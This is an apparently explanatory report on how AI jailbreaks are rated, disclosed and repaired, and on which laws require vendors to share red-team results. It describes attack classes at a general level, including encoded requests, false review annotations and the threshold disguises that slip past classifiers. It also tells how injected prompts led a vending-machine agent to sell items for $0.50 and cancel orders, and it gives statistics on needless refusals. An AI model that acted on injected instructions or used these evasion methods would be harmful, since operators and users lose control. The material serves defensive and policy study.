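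Capability gain also sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the Forum's rating. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other components, while another scores 3, 3, 2 and 2. Both add up to 10, although the first gives an attacker little new capability. A ceiling can keep the first one's rating down. The Forum adds that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful, but it falls under the platform's ordinary policies and security ratings.

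Not every scale depends on capability gain. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses a score that depends partly on how many companies a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of harmful subjects it works on + 0.30 × average fidelity of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. If it worked on only one vendor and two models, it would score 5.2. The formula has no term for what an attacker could already do with other tools, so a jailbreak could score highly and still be CJS-0. The CJS rating is therefore a better guide to how urgently each vendor should act, though 0DIN's score is better for judging how many vendors need a warning. 0DIN says it uses its score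 to sort hundreds of reports a month.

### The case that disclosure is broken

Vendors have a motive to underrate jailbreaks because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this motive and the use of private rubrics make vendors' ratings hard to trust. What one company rates most serious may barely concern another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale and want other vendors to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. Techzine is warier in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. It agrees that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, while admitting that it knows few details. But it sees Anthropic as trying to write the rules for the whole industry. A shared scale makes ratings easier to compare, but it only partly resolves the conflict of interest as long as vendors score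 their own failures.

NDAs make those ratings harder to challenge. A researcher who thinks a vendor has underrated a jailbreak can't show it to anyone else, and one who refuses to sign may have no safe way to report it. Probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the vendor's usage policy, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, which the NDAs are meant to prevent.

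Vendors have good reasons for some secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the vendor blocks it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should withhold full prompts and harmful answers. Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right about even some jailbreaks, an embargo of a few months would end before those were fixed.

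Vendors may also leave reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits. A company that records a report of a dangerous flaw creates evidence that it knew about the flaw, which could help someone who later sues it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this explanation but don't show that any vendor has left a report unanswered for this reason.

The White House also doesn't plan to publish a framework it has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic for judging the cyber risks of new models, according to Semafor's *View*. *View* argues that some of what the government learns could have strategic value and is worth keeping private. But if officials and a vendor disagree about another jailbreak, the public may again not know what standard the officials applied.

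### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose several changes that vendors could make now. NDAs would still cover prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms once the vendor had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could always tell governments and other affected vendors. Each vendor would publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and if a vendor overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off and the case would appear in published statistics. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.

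A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade the findings against one rubric, and notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund financed by the laboratories. It would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long the vendor took to fix it.

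The clearinghouse would remove the largest conflict of interest, because the vendor would no longer grade the report. But it would also gather working jailbreaks for many models in one place, making it a valuable target for thieves, so it would need excellent security. The change to NDAs is easier to defend and needs no new institution. Keeping a prompt secret after a fix can still be sensible, since old jailbreaks sometimes work on newer models, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but this doesn't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was or how long the repair took.

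In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities released FLARE-AI, a first attempt at shared reporting of AI flaws. The open-source tool sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process. The project is at an early stage, and vendors can choose whether to respond.

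## How do vendors fix what red teams find, and do the fixes hold?

A model and its classifiers learn their behaviour from examples, so a vendor that accepts a jailbreak report usually can't fix the problem by correcting a line of code. It has to retrain them, put another barrier in front of them, or limit who can use them. Almost any of these fixes will stop the exact prompt in the report. It is much harder to tell whether a fix also stops similar prompts, and how many harmless requests it blocks.

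### The available repairs

The quickest fix is usually for the vendor to add a rule that rejects messages containing a phrase or format from the red team's report. This may take only hours and doesn't change the model, but an attacker can get around the rule by changing the wording, and the rule also rejects legitimate messages that happen to match.

Retraining a classifier takes longer but can stop more attacks. The vendor collects or generates more attacks like the reported one, adds harmless requests that resemble them, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. The new classifier usually blocks more harmless requests too. Anthropic had a new classifier ready about three weeks after it released Fable 5, in response to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. Vendors could work faster. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that trains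 away newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Further safety training changes the model's own refusals, so it also helps where no classifier is running. It is slow because the developer has to retrain the model and repeat its other tests, and customers may have to wait for the next version. Retraining can also change the model's responses on unrelated topics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share a weakness.

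Restricting an account can stop an attacker, but it doesn't block the technique they used. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, remove its access to the riskiest capabilities, or ban it. A business that serves many people through the API can include an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole business. A banned attacker may open a new account or pass the jailbreak on to others. OpenAI also acknowledges that this kind of enforcement is "a coarse tool", because defenders' work can look like an attack.

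Restricting the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users gives some protection even against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, but legitimate users must apply and wait. The most drastic fix is to withdraw the model. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it stopped the jailbreak but also left every user without the model. Holding a model back before launch, as OpenAI did while it strengthened Astra's safeguards, is less disruptive because no customer depends on the model yet.

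### One prompt or a whole class

Suppose an attacker gets past a classifier by writing a harmful request in a simple code. If the vendor blocks only that code, the attacker can switch to another. To prevent all such attacks, the vendor has to make the classifier recognise the harmful content however the attacker disguises it.

Anthropic described both kinds of repair in its 2025 account of work with the US and UK government institutes. The testers found that false annotations, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the text, could get past early versions of its classifiers, and the company patched this. They also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the underlying class of weakness instead of patching the one jailbreak. It also says that its improved detection now catches disguised content regardless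 of the encoding. The account includes no test results to support this claim and no information on how long any of the repairs took.

Such a claim needs a test on attacks of the same kind that the developer did not use to make the fix (held-out variants). *Rapid Response* (2024) tested several defences this way. Each defence learned from a few examples of a jailbreak strategy, then faced both similar attacks and variants that differed from the examples. All the defences made the variants less successful than against the unprotected model, and more examples helped. But guard models, which are language models that check requests much like a safety classifier, kept more of their effect on the variants than filters that looked for text patterns or similarity to known attacks. The models are old, but there is little reason to think that pattern-matching has become better at recognising reworded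 attacks.

A repair can also reopen an old weakness, so vendors need regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after every change. The made-up results below show why a vendor needs several kinds of test:

| Test | Before the repair | After blocking a phrase | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompts that succeed | 90% | 0% | 2% |
| Held-out variants that succeed | 90% | 75% | 10% |
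| Previously fixed jailbreaks that succeed | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 3% | 3% | 6% |

If a vendor tested only the reported prompts, it would prefer to block the phrase, even though three quarters of the variants would still work. Retraining stopped most of the variants, but it let some old jailbreaks work again and doubled the number of harmless requests blocked. The vendor could retrain with some of the old jailbreaks added to the training data and keep the rest for the next test.

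OpenAI says it runs regression tests on Astra to make sure all the jailbreaks from previous testing periods remain covered. This is good practice because old jailbreaks can still work, as a public one did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a set of saved jailbreaks is a static test, and if the developer has also trained on it, passing shows only that the model has learned to resist those attacks.

Red teams can also test how much a fast repair process helps. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* points out that a red team with a universal jailbreak can send all its prepared requests at once. Someone making a weapon would have other work to do between questions, so a daily repair might stop them after only a few answers. The paper therefore proposes running the repair process every 24 hours or after the red team has obtained N harmful answers, whichever comes first, where N is the largest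 number of answers a real attacker could use in a day. N may be small for laboratory work, but an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack can make hundreds of requests quickly, so a daily repair would probably offer less protection there.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
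| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, exfiltration of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (an authorised break-in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
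| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistakes |

The second category is the hardest because the classifier sees only the conversation and usually can't check whether the user has permission.

The safety margin consists of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. For example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk, and clearly harmful requests score 80 or more. If the classifier blocks only requests that score 80 or more, a request that would score 90 gets through if an attacker disguises it so that it scores 75. If the threshold is 60, the same disguise fails, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 60 and 80.

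With the lower threshold, a weak disguise that reduces a request's score from 65 to 55 might still get it through. This would be a jailbreak, but the attacker would gain only an answer that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic thinks all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, were of this minor kind. The company had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

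Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more requests that Anthropic itself considers benign during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure was measured only on the reported technique, not on variants. CAISI also tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic reports only CAISI's favourable general verdict.

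In August, Anthropic retuned another of the model's classifiers to block less. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules for what to block, asked experts for comments, created new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms should notice the difference, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

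The 85% figure measures how much less often the classifier intervenes, which doesn't show that it still catches dangerous requests as well as before. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate of missed requests. Buyers can therefore treat the drop in interventions as measured, though only by the vendor, but should regard the classifier's unchanged safety as a claim.

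Better training can in principle make a model both less likely to answer unsafe requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, whereas moving the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other. OpenAI says Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects. But before launch, OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended. Both statements can be true if the first is about the model's trained refusals and the second is about the whole system customers will use, including the filters and monitors around the model.

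### Repairs made with government institutes

The fastest documented repair is for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in it in July 2025. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent. Under certain circumstances, this combined attack would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The repair was probably fast because part of the problem was ordinary software, so this case is a poor guide to how long it takes to repair a model's refusals. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

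The UK institute's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards is closer to the subject of refusals. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. The testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to further classifier training and others to changes in the product or its enforcement of OpenAI's policies. For example, in some configurations harmful content could enter or leave the system without passing through moderation, which more classifier training could not have fixed.

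According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would normally lead to a ban. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, so the ban is a reasonable prediction rather than an observed result. The repeated attacks make this better evidence than a single patch would be, but OpenAI gives no success rates or hours of effort from before and after the fixes.

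The institutes' own statements add little to the companies' posts, and both refer readers to those posts for details. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it had deep access to both companies' systems, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says that the work led to concrete security improvements. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. This is strong evidence that some safeguards have improved, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any fix. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

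Its later tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards are less reassuring. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the UK testers took six hours to build a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the testers could not check the final result because the version they received had a configuration problem. Outside red teams did confirm that later versions were more resistant to previously seen attacks, and the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks those teams had found and verified.

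The UK testers found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI appears to be blocking individual jailbreaks faster than it fixes the general class they belong to.

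Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the exact policy wording and the safety monitor's reasoning, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. An attacker without this access would probably need much longer. FAR.AI, whose testers did not have it, found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 static attacks on the same model. Four private firms also tested GPT-5.6 over more than a month, and OpenAI says it had dealt with all their findings by launch.

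OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The company tested the best one by having an attacker use it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10.0%, and after further repairs, 0%. This is a clear improvement against a capable attack, but OpenAI retested with the same jailbreak that had guided the repairs. The experience with the UK testers suggests that the result would have been less impressive with different jailbreaks.

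### GPT-Red

Human red-teamers can't produce enough attacks to train a model on, so OpenAI has automated part of their work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that tries an attack, reads the response and adjusts. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It rewarded the attacker for each valid, successful attack, and the defenders for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender that refused everything would score well.

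GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections, not requests for harmful help. OpenAI tested it on a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, using scenarios it had not been trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers broke it in 13%. This is good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but GPT-5.1 was already an old model by July 2026. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts each side was allowed, which may explain part of the gap.

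OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used GPT-Red's precursors to train each production model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override instructions that take priority, such as the system prompt. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked for needless refusals and found that the model's normal abilities were unaffected, but it gives no figures.

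The 0.05% failure rate comes from scenarios that OpenAI held back from training, which makes it a better test than repeating the training attacks. But GPT-Red generated the attacks for both training and testing, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned to resist its usual methods, and a different attacker could succeed more often. On a separate set of known attacks hidden in search results and other tool outputs, OpenAI reports that Sol resisted 91.0%, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. Because these attacks came from another source, the result supports the claim of real progress. The two tests cover different kinds of injection, but the 9% failure rate on the second is a reason not to treat 0.05% as Sol's general failure rate.

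The improvement also doesn't seem to have carried over to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test of long, adaptive jailbreak conversations, which OpenAI runs without the outer safeguards. The GPT-Red results are therefore little reassurance for a customer worried about users asking for harmful help.

The results are more relevant to businesses that build agents. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. When OpenAI published the results, the new safeguards for the machine were still in testing.

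### Whether later versions keep the gains

Gemini 3 Pro's greater willingness to argue for terrorism than its predecessor shows that safeguards can weaken from one version to the next. OpenAI's figures for biology show a gentler decline alongside a large drop in needless refusals. The table converts the scores in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 into error rates:

| Error | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
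|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the most severe requests | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Needless refusals of harmless requests | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

OpenAI calls the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol a slight safety regression, even though it had added training data on the kinds of request that earlier models wrongly answered or wrongly refused. Depending on the number of requests, chance could explain the small differences in the first row. But both kinds of unsafe answer became more common in each new version, so a real trade-off seems likely. Many customers would accept it, given how often GPT-5.4 refused harmless questions.

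These rates describe the model without its outer safeguards. In a separate test, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and missed 5.2%. If the model and the monitor failed independently, about 0.3% of the most severe requests would get past both (5.7% of 5.2%). This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitor, and the two tests used different requests. The monitor caught only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases, so customers can't assume it makes up for weak refusals equally well on every topic.

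Astra refused 91.5% of the time on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest reported gain from one model to the next. OpenAI credits new training techniques. The gain is less meaningful if Astra was trained on those jailbreaks or close variants, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it was in the post that announced the figure.

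## What must providers disclose about their testing, and to whom?

OpenAI was free not to say whether it had trained Astra on its test jailbreaks, because vendors decide most of what they publish about their testing. The law has more to say about what regulators receive. Who else gets to read a test result depends on who they are:

| Who receives it | What they can expect | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
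| The public | System cards, safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments | Company practice, state law |
| Regulators | Technical documentation, incident reports | EU and state law |
| Businesses that build on the model | Information about its abilities, limits and integration | EU law |
| Particular customers | Whatever the contract provides | Negotiation or, for US agencies, purchasing rules |

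A regulator may therefore hold a detailed account of a vendor's red teaming that the vendor's largest customer has no right to see.

### What developers publish

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its safety testing. Developers don't follow a common format, so two of them can both report on jailbreaks and still answer different questions. OpenAI and Anthropic published the following about two models they released in the summer of 2026:

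| | OpenAI on GPT-5.6 | Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Fable 5, compared with earlier public models |
| Safeguards on or off | Off in some tests, on in others | On in the adaptive test |
| Attempt budget | Over 700,000 hours of processor time for an automated search | 400 turns on a short hacking task; over 1,000 hours for a bug bounty |
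| Over-refusal | 1.1% of harmless requests in a biology test | Classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| Outside testers | UK institute, four private firms | UK institute, an outside partner, bounty hunters |
| Fixes | Success with one strong jailbreak fell from 10% to 0% | After launch, a new classifier blocked one reported technique over 99% of the time |

Hardly any row allows a direct comparison. Hours of processor time can't be converted into hours of a bounty hunter's time. OpenAI's 1.1% is the share of harmless biology requests that the model refused with its outer safeguards off, while Anthropic's 5% is a ceiling on the share of all sessions in which a classifier intervened, rightly or wrongly. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so Fable 5's classifiers could intervene in under 5% of sessions even though they blocked almost every biology question at launch.

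A reader also needs the judge's error rates to correct any published failure rate.

In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported automated safety results as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed whether the model had improved but not how often it failed. In its Grok 4.1 card from the same month, xAI reported the share of harmful requests that the model answered, with and without jailbreaks, and separately how often its input filter missed dangerous questions. xAI's format is more useful to a buyer because a rate can be understood without the previous model's card. Both companies have since released newer models, so these cards are evidence of how the companies report, not of how their current products behave.

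A system card also goes out of date quickly. By September, Anthropic had changed both the cyber and biology classifiers that Fable 5 launched with, so the launch documents no longer described the safeguards in use.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this practice mandatory. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card.

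The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a model's help with weapons of mass destruction. A developer therefore has to summarise its assessment of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but probably not its tests of whether the model writes convincing phishing emails. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

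California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A jailbreak that a red team finds doesn't normally count as a critical safety incident, because the definition mostly covers actual harm or loss of control. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a customer can't get them by filing a request.

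New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. In November 2026 the state's attorney general set up a unit to lead enforcement of the act, according to a notice published alongside the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert on federal contracts, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

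Neither California nor New York gives customers a right to see the red-team report behind a published summary. Customers can read what is available to the public, and they can complain to the attorney general if they think a developer has misled them.

Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor can compare a developer's claims with its internal records, which a reader of a system card can't do. But a duty to undergo an audit does not in itself oblige the developer to give customers the auditor's full findings.

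### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats regulators and business customers separately, and it gives each its own list. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep the technical documentation described in Annex XI and to hand it over when the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, or a national authority asks. The same article requires the provider to give the information in Annex XII to businesses that want to build the model into their own AI systems. The two lists overlap on how to use the model but not on how well it withstood testing:

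| Subject | Annex XI (regulators, on request) | Annex XII (businesses building on the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions and tools for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Data used for training and testing | Yes, in more detail | Yes, including type and origin |
| Evaluation methods and results | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Not listed |
| Internal and external adversarial testing | Yes, where applicable, for models with systemic risk | Not listed |
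| Alignment and fine-tuning | Yes, where applicable, for models with systemic risk | Not listed |

The Act presumes "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models, for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must describe the testing to the AI Office on request, but the Act doesn't require them to show that description to businesses that build on the model.

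Such a business can still argue that it should be told about the test results. Annex XII is a minimum, and Article 53 says the information must give the business "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. A known weakness to jailbreaks is surely a limitation, especially for someone building a public chatbot. However, the same article protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so a vendor could reply that a general warning is enough. The argument seems to support a request for a summary of the results, but probably not for the attack transcripts.

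Many customers can't use even this argument, because Annex XII is for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A law firm whose staff use someone else's finished chatbot isn't entitled to the Annex XII information.

The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with these duties. Its safety chapter covers much more than Annex XI. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model with systemic risk, without waiting for a request. The report covers the evaluations and safeguards and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these examples to check whether a judge's labels look sensible. In most cases, signatories must also use independent outside evaluators.

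The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summarised version of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. The Code's transparency chapter is more useful to business customers. Signatories agree to answer requests for further information that a business needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product, normally within 14 days. A customer relying on Article 53 can therefore cite a deadline, although the signatory still has to agree that the customer needs the information.

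In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A business that builds on Grok therefore has its rights under Article 53 but can't rely on the 14-day commitment unless xAI has since accepted it.

### The US government as a customer

US agencies buy many of the same models as private companies, and their purchasing rules show what information a large customer can obtain by making disclosure a condition of sale. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the main terms in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum implements an executive order against ideological bias in language models and covers most models that agencies buy, apart from those in national security systems.

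Every agency seeking to buy a language model must ask the vendor for four things: the acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides; and a way for users to report biased answers. OMB notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card.

An agency that needs more assurance can ask for further information. OMB's examples include the system prompts that guide the model's answers, the types of output that filters restrict, the vendor's use of red teaming, and the methods and results of its bias tests. A reseller may also have to disclose any filters, prompts or fine-tuning it has added. This disclosure would help any customer, because a developer's system card can't describe safeguards that someone else added.

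The memo is a limited precedent for misuse testing, though. OMB lists red teaming as a way to find biased answers, and it wants any extra requests to focus on whether the model is truthful and neutral. If the system card didn't cover how often jailbreaks get working malware out of a model, an agency that wanted to know would have to write its own requirement. OMB does let agencies use the disclosures more widely when they compare offers, provided the solicitation includes the relevant criteria.

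OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data from vendors, such as a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It accepts that a reseller may have less information than the developer. But agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

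### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, has written more detailed terms. Its clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, became less demanding in some respects as industry objected. The first draft, from March 2026, would have required contractors to disclose how they trained their models and their systems' limitations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft expressly excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets.

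GSA issued the final wording on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation that the agency can use before formal rulemaking, although Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls it a final rule in its headline. In its memo on these changes, GSA (2026) states that a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, and that formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. The clause is therefore binding in the contracts that contain it, but its wording could still change.

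The GSA clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause covers new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and that officials can add it to existing contracts. The clause overrides a vendor's standard commercial terms where the two conflict.

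Much of the clause concerns data, but it also sets deadlines for telling the government about changes and failures. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* gives the one for weakened safeguards, and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives the others:

| Event | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| It adds or replaces a model | 30 days in advance |
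| A model's provider retires it | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
| A material change weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse | Within 7 days |
| It materially violates the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| A security incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day notice is the most relevant to refusals. A private customer often learns that a new version refuses less only by testing it, whereas a government customer should now hear from the contractor. The word "material" weakens the requirement. OpenAI described the change in biology refusals from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol as a slight regression, and a contractor could reasonably conclude that such a change doesn't require a notice. The contractor may also not know about the change. Legal 500 points out that a company that builds a third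 party's model into its product depends on that party for the information but remains responsible to the government.

According to FedScoop, the government also reserves the right to run its own automated assessments of the model for safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors, and to suspend the model's use at any time. The right to test may be more useful than a document, because vendors' usage policies usually forbid such tests and the government can run them on the configuration it has bought. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors must supply guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how the model is set up. That duty seems to concern configuration more than red-team results.

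OMB requires agencies to write its two "Unbiased AI Principles" into their contracts, but GSA removed most of that language from its final clause and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual. Agencies may therefore need to add their own terms to satisfy OMB.

None of these rules gives a private company any rights, but they set a useful precedent. Developers that sell to agencies must already have a system card and a use policy ready to hand over, and some of their sales channels now come with a duty to report weakened safeguards. A vendor that accepts these terms from the government will find it harder to tell a private customer, such as a bank, that it can't meet them.

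### Evidence from outside

Researchers can also test models against the Code of Practice's risk categories without a provider's documents. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool for this, EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index. It sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into the four risks the Code prioritises: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The version in the paper covers 18 models.

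The pipeline tests each item in three stages. The model first receives the item exactly as published. This result is only a reference point and doesn't count towards the score, because a model may have seen a public benchmark in training. Next, the model receives four altered versions. These change the wording, tone or framing, or require the model to reconsider, but the harm should stay the same. Finally, another model builds a realistic work setting around the request, with a system prompt, documents, earlier messages and some pressure to complete the task. Where a benchmark has no fixed answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna score the responses independently.

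A reader can then average the scores or take the lowest one, the worst case. The worst case is the better guide to an attacker's chances. If a model scores 100 on four of an item's five altered versions and 20 on the other, its average is 84 but its worst-case score is 20. Across the 18 models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues switched from the average to the worst case.

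The worst-case score also magnifies the pipeline's errors. A human rater found that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm. If the other 17% were spread at random, about 61% of items would have at least one version, out of five altered versions, that tested something else. Some of those versions would be easier for the model and others harder, and the worst-case score selects the hard ones. Part of the 14-to-37-point fall may therefore come from changes in the question rather than inconsistent safeguards.

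The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.82). But the judges come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the best overall scores (73.5 and 67.5 out of 100), and they may score their makers' models too leniently.

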